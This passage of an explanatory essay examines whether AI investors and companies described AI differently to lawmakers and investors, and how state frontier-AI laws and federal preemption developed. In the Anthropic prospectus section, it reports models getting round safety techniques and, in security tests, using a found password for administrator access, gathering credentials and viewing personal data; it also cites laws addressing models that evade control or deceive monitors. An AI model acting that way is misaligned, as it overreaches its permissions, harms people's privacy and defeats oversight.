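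Some critics thought the order's voluntary review relied too heavily on companies' goodwill, according to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*. That objection is hard to answer, because the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to stay out. OpenAI published its own plan for federal vetting, which Gizmodo describes as stricter than the president's. Before the order appeared, others had feared that officials would use any review to hold back models whose answers they disliked or to extract favours from companies. Making the review voluntary reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse.

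a16z went on publishing the opposite case. In Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*, an interview posted that July, Sinofsky argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they fully understood it, and that existing laws might already cover many of the risks. In 2023 the firm had told two governments that science had solved the problem of understanding these models. The two positions can both be held, since officials may be ignorant of what engineers know, but the second is much easier to defend.

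### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related scholarly argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world slowly, over decades, as technologies usually do, and that people will have time to adapt. They don't mean that AI is weak, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

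They separate three steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent better methods, companies build those methods into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories around a small motor on each machine instead of one big steam engine. In hospitals and other places where errors can kill, caution and existing law slow adoption further. So a model with an impressive test score may have little effect on the world for years.

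They also doubt that greater intelligence brings unlimited power, because power also depends on tools, money and permission, and people will have AI tools too. They expect to control AI with methods engineers already use on other complex systems, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a program may access. They put the main defences against misuse outside the model. Someone writing a phishing email asks for an ordinary message, so the model cannot detect its purpose, and email filters are a better place to stop it.

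Perault or Ng could have made much of this argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor favor different policies. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would leave society fragile when they failed. They admit that they may be wrong about the future, so they want measures that would help whether or not they are right. These include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. SB 1047 included several of these measures, so a legislator who accepted their whole account of AI would still have had good reason to support parts of the bill, though not its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

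Mythos partly supports the essay's argument and partly undermines it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can run them first and fix what they find. Anthropic put that idea into practice by letting large software companies use the model early, but this worked because one company chose to wait. The slow spread of technology through hospitals and factories also gives little protection against hacking, because a criminal doesn't need to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or redesign a building before using a new tool.

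### Sincere or strategic?

A person may give a low estimate of AI's abilities because the evidence seems to support it, or because it is useful against a bill. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't establish which reason they had. Casado told the audience at the Fortune conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." He added that he had been driving the conversation in the fight over SB 1047 and should not have been.

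The strongest evidence that someone downplayed AI's abilities strategically would be a private message admitting that he didn't believe what he told lawmakers. Repeating a claim after learning that it was false would be nearly as strong. It would also be evidence if a speaker's estimate of AI rose whenever he wanted subsidies and fell whenever he faced a rule. A wrong estimate alone would not count, because people on every side of this dispute have made bad forecasts.

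By these tests LeCun looks sincere. He said much the same thing for years to both scientists and politicians, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company on the premise that language models are the wrong approach. People rarely risk their careers on a claim they don't believe. Sacks also looks sincere, because he changed his mind about hacking when he saw the evidence, even though this favoured a company he had been attacking for months. Mensch's 2026 testimony to the French parliament on cyberattacks likewise did not support the comparison with C that he had once relied on.

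The black-box claim is the least defensible of these arguments. One commenter on *EIS XIII* accused a16z of telling governments "bald faced lies", while Casper partly blamed researchers who had oversold their results. Carmack's explanation suggests that he, at least, was careless. Casado repeated the claim to senators a month after the letter, but nobody has produced evidence that he knew then that it was false, so the charge of lying remains unproved. Leaving the claim uncorrected after admitting the error is harder to excuse.

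a16z's evidence to the House of Lords also contained a very high estimate of AI. In passages that Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* reproduces, the firm predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy, and warned that countries which fell behind could lose ground in cybersecurity, intelligence and modern warfare. Someone can believe this and also believe that engineers understand the models well enough to control them. But a technology that decides wars is a poor match for a toaster, and a company that describes AI one way to legislators and another way to investors, who can sue over misleading statements, would have more explaining to do.

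## Did the same firms tell investors something different?

Critics of the campaign against model-level rules accuse AI companies and their backers of telling lawmakers that AI is a tool like any other while telling investors that it will transform the world. A firm that did this would have misled one of the two audiences.

Badly matched quotations make it easy to accuse a firm of telling lawmakers one thing and investors another. A fair comparison needs a statement to each audience, made by the same speaker at about the same time and about the same property of AI. Hardly any pairs of public statements meet these conditions, partly because venture capital firms raise money in private.

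### Why companies warn investors

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules require the company to describe the main risks of the investment in this statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

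A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is poor evidence that executives expect one, because even a remote danger can be important enough to disclose. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both the probability of an uncertain event and its size. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $5 billion, which most shareholders would want to know about.

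Warnings also protect the company. A 1995 law shields many forecasts from private lawsuits if meaningful cautions accompany them, which helps explain why Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) opens with a reminder that actual results may differ. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so a company selling shares for the first time has even more reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify. In its letter, a16z argued against SB 1047's sworn risk certificates by citing research on financial reporting, which found that analysts' decisions get worse past a certain amount of disclosure. By that reasoning, a long list of risk factors is weak evidence of what a company believes.

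Statements about the past deserve more weight. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over warnings that described a problem as possible when it had already happened. Companies also risk penalties under securities law if they exaggerate. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC accused them of making false claims about their use of AI.

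### The paired statements

| Firm | The large claim | The case against regulation | What does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | June 2023: Andreessen writes that AI may be the best thing civilisation has made | Same essay: AI will no more come alive than a toaster | Importance versus having a will; neither half is addressed to investors |
| a16z | September 2024: the firm helps finance Safe Superintelligence, a start-up | August 2024: it tells Wiener that SB 1047's benefits to California are "essentially nil" | An investment is not a statement |
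| Meta | February 2024: Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, tells investors that Meta needs to build general intelligence | May 2024: LeCun posts that researchers lack even the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat | Two speakers; an aim versus the state of research |
| Meta | July 2025: Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's AI has begun to improve itself | 2024: Meta tells lawmakers that SB 1047 would deter innovation | A year apart; AI's abilities versus the cost of a law |
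| OpenAI | September 2024: Altman writes that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away | August 2024: OpenAI says that Congress should regulate, not California | AI's abilities versus the choice of regulator; his essay addresses the public |

### Andreessen Horowitz

Shin (2023), summarising Andreessen's essay for Fortune, lists what Andreessen expected AI to provide: a tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and political leader, fewer deaths in war, and eventually a solution to the climate crisis. On the same day, Andreessen compared AI to a toaster to deny that it has a will of its own. The two claims concern different properties and don't contradict each other, since a machine could teach every child without wanting anything.

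His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, is harder to reconcile with the firm's later arguments. He wrote that engineers are "literally making sand think", that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. He still held that people will always be the masters of technology, but the manifesto conflicts with the claim that technology is neutral. It credits AI for saving patients and blames people who hold it back, while Midha and Perault hold the user responsible when AI helps a criminal. If people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it would have prevented, people who hurry it should bear some responsibility for deaths it makes possible.

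Andreessen could answer that the lives saved will far outnumber the lives lost. That may be true, but it is a forecast about harms and benefits. Anyone who relies on it has to compare each proposed duty on developers with the harm it might prevent, and can't rule out such duties just by saying that technology is neutral.

a16z's fund announcements show how much money it has at stake. The firm announced $7.2 billion in new funds in April 2024, two months before its campaign against SB 1047, and more than $15 billion in January 2026, when Horowitz called AI and crypto the key architectures of the future. In its letter to Wiener, the firm said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital. These figures explain why a16z cares about AI law, but they don't describe the technology.

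The announcements also don't show what a16z tells the pension funds, endowments and other investors whose money it manages. The firm raises that money through private offerings, and it says on its website that its posts are not directed at investors. A podcast or blog post is therefore weak evidence of what a16z told its investors, even if it makes grand claims. Antifraud rules still apply to private offerings, but outsiders can't read the offering documents.

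In August 2024, a16z told Wiener that a law on the safety of advanced models would do California almost no good. A month later, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a16z and other investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which had about ten employees and no product. Its founders called building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time.

An investor can back a founder without believing the founder's claims. A $100 million stake with a 5 percent chance of a sixtyfold return is worth $300 million on average, even though the investor will probably lose the whole stake. a16z can also say that "essentially nil" described what the bill would add to existing criminal law, not the danger from superintelligence. These replies remove the contradiction, but if a 5 percent chance of superintelligence is enough to justify a $100 million investment,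 legislators may reasonably think it is enough to justify a safety plan.

The investment supports one of a16z's claims, that start-ups would spend more than $100 million on a single training run. A company with ten employees and $1 billion might well do so. The firm also argued, in a footnote to the letter, that even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. But a safety programme costing $500,000 a year would add half a percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. A company that couldn't afford the programme couldn't afford the training run either, so it would not have been a developer under the bill.

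### Meta

Meta is a better test, because Zuckerberg talks to investors every quarter and shareholders can sue over what he tells them. On 1 February 2024, six days before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Zuckerberg told investors he had once thought Meta could manage by solving only some of AI's problems, but now believed its products would need models that could reason, plan, write code and remember. LeCun made his remark about the house cat three months later. The two men's statements were compatible at that point, since a company can aim to build something that nobody yet knows how to design.

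By July 2025 the two messages were further apart. Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was coming "sooner rather than later". *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (Axios, 2025) reports that he still thought it was probably years away. In the transcript of the call (Meta, 2025), he also describes "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and calls the improvement slow but undeniable. The 1995 law protects forecasts, so it would help him less if this claim about existing systems proved false.

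LeCun, who was still at Meta, thought language models were the wrong approach, so Zuckerberg was giving investors a view of the company's prospects that its most famous scientist rejected. LeCun had always been open about his doubts, and the simplest explanation is that the two disagreed. In the January 2026 earnings release, Zuckerberg still looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence" that year (Meta, 2026).

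On the day of the July call, Zuckerberg also wrote in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open-source. Less than two weeks earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. The refusal doesn't contradict the letter, because Zuckerberg could take the dangers seriously and still think the code was badly written.

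The letter was also consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier position on open models. In April 2024, before the Senate voted on SB 1047, he had told an interviewer that Meta would not release a model's weights if its abilities made that irresponsible. That position doesn't fit the neutrality thesis. If some models are too dangerous to publish, the danger depends partly on the model, and the developer can judge it before anyone uses it.

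Meta warned shareholders in its annual report for 2024 that it could not control how other people used the AI technologies it made available, or guarantee that nobody would use them in cyberattacks. Supporters of SB 1047 could have quoted this warning, but Meta could equally have used it against the bill, since it is hard to hold a company responsible for copies of its models that it cannot control.

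### OpenAI

In a notice about its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI advised early investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would have in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. It told the public much the same. In February 2023 it wrote that AGI could bring enormous benefits and serious dangers, and in May Altman signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

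Three events in 2024 happened within six weeks. OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047 on 21 August, Altman published his essay about superintelligence on 23 September, and the company announced on 2 October that it had raised $6.6 billion. But the letter asked for federal rules and warned that engineers would leave California. It did not call AI harmless or deny that superintelligence might arrive soon. Someone who expected superintelligence within ten years could have written the letter, though that expectation makes waiting for Congress riskier.

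OpenAI contradicted itself most clearly in what it told governments. In May 2023, Altman recommended licences for the most capable systems to a Senate committee. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that a similar rule, requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI, would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, possibly because his company's position in the market had changed.

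OpenAI had earlier come closer to the tool argument in a 2022 paper for European officials, which became public the following year. The company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Altman was soon asking American senators to license future models. He could consistently hold both views because GPT-3 was far weaker than the models he wanted licensed, but the law European officials were writing would apply to those later models too.

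OpenAI's risk factors would make a better comparison, but outsiders can't read them because the company submitted its draft S-1 confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Altman published a post alongside the announcement. He argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, a position close to Andreessen's.

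### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. On the cover, it told investors that the law requires it to balance their profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Use-level regulation relies heavily on making wrongdoers pay afterwards, and nobody could pay for a loss of that size.

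Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI models. Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter has about 37 pages of risk factors. For the reason a16z gave, the length of these sections is better evidence about a company's lawyers than about its technology.

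The events Anthropic disclosed are more useful. It told investors about the four security tests, already public, in which its models got into outside systems. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

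Anthropic's amendments show how the wording of a risk factor can change once the event it warns of has happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the risk factor. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

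The day before that last amendment, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The report's statement is about one model and the amendment's is about the company's whole research programme, so both can be true, as Zinner points out. He found no separate announcement of the new finding on the company's website, so readers of the securities filing learned of it first.

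An earlier report is more troubling. In August, Anthropic told the public that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Although 1.97 is less than two, readers of the public report could not tell how close the figure was.

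Anthropic's filing is mostly consistent with its lobbying on regulation. The company has backed model-level laws in California, and its filing lists regulation among the risks to its business, as nearly every company's does. These positions are compatible because a company that supports a law still has to warn its shareholders about the cost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down AI's dangers when addressing investors, the opposite of what critics usually allege. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, a figure nobody could guess from a warning that AI "could" pose such a risk. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's figure is a personal estimate and the S-1 is a company's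 legal document. Still, it comes closer to passing the four-part test than most of the comparisons used against opponents of regulation, and it involves a company that supports regulation.

The filing is also a poor guide to AI's risks to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, so a harm that didn't affect the company's profits might never appear in a filing, even if it hurt many people.

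### Which contradictions remain?

A defender of the firms can say that a tool may be both transformative and controllable, like electricity, to which Andreessen compared AI. This is a good answer to the claim that praising AI's importance concedes that it is dangerous. Whether the comparison holds depends on how well people control AI in practice, and better evidence of that than slogans comes from records such as Anthropic's four incidents.

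Great benefits don't imply catastrophic risks either. Vaccines have saved hundreds of millions of lives without raising fears of catastrophe. But this defence is weaker where the same ability produces both the benefit and the danger. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had reversed the goal of an AI model designed to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, which would have been much harder. Even so, the skill at designing medicines that investors pay for can also be used to design poisons.

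Given these replies, none of the five pairs in the table is a strict contradiction. Altman did contradict himself on licensing, but he was advising senators both times. Zuckerberg and LeCun contradicted each other in 2025, but neither contradicted himself. It is very hard to believe both a16z's claim that start-ups would spend $100 million on a training run and its claim that they could not afford compliance. It is also very hard to reconcile the manifesto's praise for technology with the firm's refusal to let the people who make it take any blame. Both conflicts are within a16z's public argument, and what it told its own investors is unknown.

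### The opposite charge

Andreessen and Sacks accuse the other side of arguing out of financial self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the bootleggers and the Baptists in 1983 to explain why a regulation often has both commercial and moral supporters. Andreessen adds that the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is banking reform after the 2008 crisis. Reformers promised it would end banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew bigger. He also suggests that people who earn salaries or grants for warning about AI are probably bootleggers.

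In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", which is nearly the opposite of "just a tool". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because the bill exempts smaller firms from its heaviest requirements.

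The mechanism Sacks had in mind is real. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained market share, although it had not written the law. SB 53 also gave Anthropic an advantage over less prepared rivals, because it was already publishing the kind of safety framework that the law made compulsory.

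SB 1047 is a bad example of regulatory capture, however. If safety rules protect the largest companies from competition, those companies should have supported the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. SB 53's revenue threshold also puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, not on the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect. The threshold may become a nuisance for some medium-sized company, but that is a much smaller problem than the cartel Andreessen feared.

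Anthropic told investors that its warnings could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage about the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but Nolan reports that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation the next month. If Anthropic had raised alarms purely for profit, these risks would have given it reasons to stop.

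This evidence has limits. The risk section of a prospectus lists what might go wrong, so readers should not expect it to explain how a reputation for caution helps to win customers or recruit researchers. The warnings also did not deter investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. And the company needs to grow very fast, because by its first amended filing it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

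That need for growth supports a different complaint about Anthropic, that it warns of a race while competing in it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In its safety policy, Anthropic lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone. A sincere company might want a law for this reason, because the law would slow its competitors too. A company seeking an advantage would give the same reason, so the reason doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

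The specific rules a company requests are more informative. A company acting as a bootlegger would ask for rules that it could meet cheaply and small rivals could not. The licences Altman proposed might have had that effect, although he told senators in 2023 that they should not burden small companies or open-source projects. Anthropic has asked for a threshold that McCandlish expects to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Even proof of regulatory capture would not settle whether a rule was worth having, just as a bootlegger's profit from a ban on alcohol does not show whether alcohol harms people.

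## Did the argument change laws or public opinion?

Opponents of SB 1047 got the veto they wanted in September 2024, but by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all placed duties on the developers of frontier models. These laws are milder than SB 1047. They mostly require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, whereas SB 1047 would also have penalised them for handling those risks badly. The campaign against SB 1047 may explain the difference, or legislators may have learned to write a less burdensome bill. Only some of the evidence helps distinguish between these explanations.

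### Three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

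| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
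| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Damages for harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation |

Requirements to publish plans and report incidents survived everywhere. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about those risks, and how they protect their model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for these precautions, so a company that promises very little complies if it does what it promised. But developers must follow their own frameworks, and a company can be fined if it promises to test whether a model helps with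 bioweapons and then skips the test.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's provisions on liability and shutdown. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. However, SB 1047 reserved those penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas California can now fine a large developer for a missing report even if nobody has been hurt.

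The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. None of the three later laws creates a comparable liability. But California did not give developers the exemption that Midha had asked for either. SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence of what it knew.

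SB 53 regulates AI at the level of the model. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find from using their models internally, before customers have access. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators who accepted that AI is only a tool would have had no reason to write these provisions.

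### What the opposition won

The best evidence that opponents changed the law comes from the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, explains that the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

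These concessions match complaints about cost, vagueness and official discretion that a16z's lawyers had made against SB 1047 in August 2024. Another change, a version of the marginal-risk argument, excluded risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. None of the changes moved a duty from developers to users or exempted a model because it was mathematics. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill even after these changes, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

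The cause of the largest change, the loss of SB 1047's liability provisions, is harder to establish. Newsom gave reasons other than the slogans for his veto, and SB 53 followed the report of an expert group he had convened. He could have reached the same result even if no investor had called AI a tool. Still, the campaign gave him considerable political cover, and his stated reasons may not have been his only ones.

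New York then followed California. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original RAISE Act let the attorney general seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and called on developers to anticipate critical harms from their products. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut those penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold. An earlier draft included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law has neither. The veto of SB 1047 therefore probably weakened New York's law too, by making SB 53 the model for other states.

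Illinois adopted a stricter version of this legislative model. Its law requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance with it. California's legislators had given up audits less than a year earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists detailed rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the audit results must be public.

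The companies had changed position too. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 315 in 2026, as did Anthropic, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Trade groups objected to the Illinois bill over its possible effects on liability and open-source work, and over doubts about the standards auditors would apply. Their objection is reasonable, since an audit's value depends on the standards used, but it concerns how to regulate developers rather than whether to regulate them.

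Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework" for AI safety and transparency. A developer that serves the whole country has to satisfy the strictest state on each point, which means Illinois on audits and New York or Illinois on how quickly to report incidents. By mid-2026, opponents had failed to prevent model-level duties but had mostly avoided new liability.

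### The fight over preemption

Opponents had meanwhile turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The bill exempted laws that treated AI like everything else. Senators tried to save the plan by tying it to federal broadband money and then by negotiating a shorter moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

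The moratorium would have blocked state laws written specifically for AI that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices, along with laws on training frontier models. It therefore did not follow the principle that lawmakers should regulate use and leave development alone. Its supporters mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. That argument is equally strong whether AI is dangerous or harmless, so they didn't need to settle whether it was just a tool.

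President Trump tried to achieve by executive order some of what the Senate had refused. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Butler is right that the order could not do so by itself, but it could threaten states with lawsuits and lost money, and courts might then strike down the laws or nervous legislators might back down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

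Colorado is the state that most plausibly gave way. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed many testing and safety requirements. But the governor had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already coming. The case also fits poorly with the theory behind "regulate use", because the state law that federal officials attacked most directly was largely about uses.

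In December 2025 a16z published its own plan for a federal law. The firm wanted Congress to set the rules for developing models and the states to police harmful conduct inside their borders. It also accepted that developers should have to disclose basic facts about a model, such as who built it, when it came out and what it is for. SB 53 already requires similar disclosures from every frontier developer, and it also requires safety frameworks from large ones. Accepting even this small duty on developers was a considerable departure from Midha's "zero liability at the model layer".

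In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July, the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a draft policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Judges don't have to follow a policy statement, because it only gives the agency's opinion.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried a compromise. Their June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. On 23 July they introduced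 the FRONTIER Act, which included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting children and their rules for companies that deploy AI and people who use it. The bill relies on the distinction between developing AI and using it that a16z has promoted for years, but it uses that distinction to divide regulation between the federal government and the states.

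By late November Trahan wanted the federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to keep laws that protected people better. Illinois could probably keep its audits under that approach. Broadband Breakfast expects the fight to centre on the wording, including who would decide which law is more protective. In early December 2026 no federal statute preempted the three state laws. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. Any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

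### The right to compute

Montana came closest to writing the "just math" argument into law. Its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, doesn't mention the slogan, but it protects the use of computers to calculate, which is what a compute threshold regulates. The act restrains the government and places almost no duties on anyone else.

Any restriction on lawful computing has to serve a compelling government interest, which the act defines as one "of the highest order" that the state can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres, such as noise. Even this act regulates a use of AI that its drafters thought dangerous, since anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk-management policy.

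If a Montana agency required a permit to train any model using more than 10^26 operations, a developer could sue, and the agency would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. The agency could easily name a compelling interest, such as preventing a biological attack, but would have much more difficulty explaining why it needed permits when California relies on published plans and incident reports. A rule that only required developers to report training runs would be more likely to survive a challenge.

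Montana's act does less to restrain the legislature that passed it, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or write an exception to it. No state statute can stop Congress from regulating AI. Montana's lawmakers tried to give the right stronger protection by deriving it from the state constitution, but judges would have to agree that the constitution supports it. New Hampshire legislators proposed amending their state's constitution to avoid that problem. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, has adopted a model bill for other states.

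Very few developers are likely to train a frontier model in Montana, so the act currently has little to restrain there. Its supporters can reasonably reply that a right is easiest to establish before anyone wants to infringe it. For now, the act is better evidence that the slogan appeals to some legislators than that American law on AI developers has changed.

### Leading the Future

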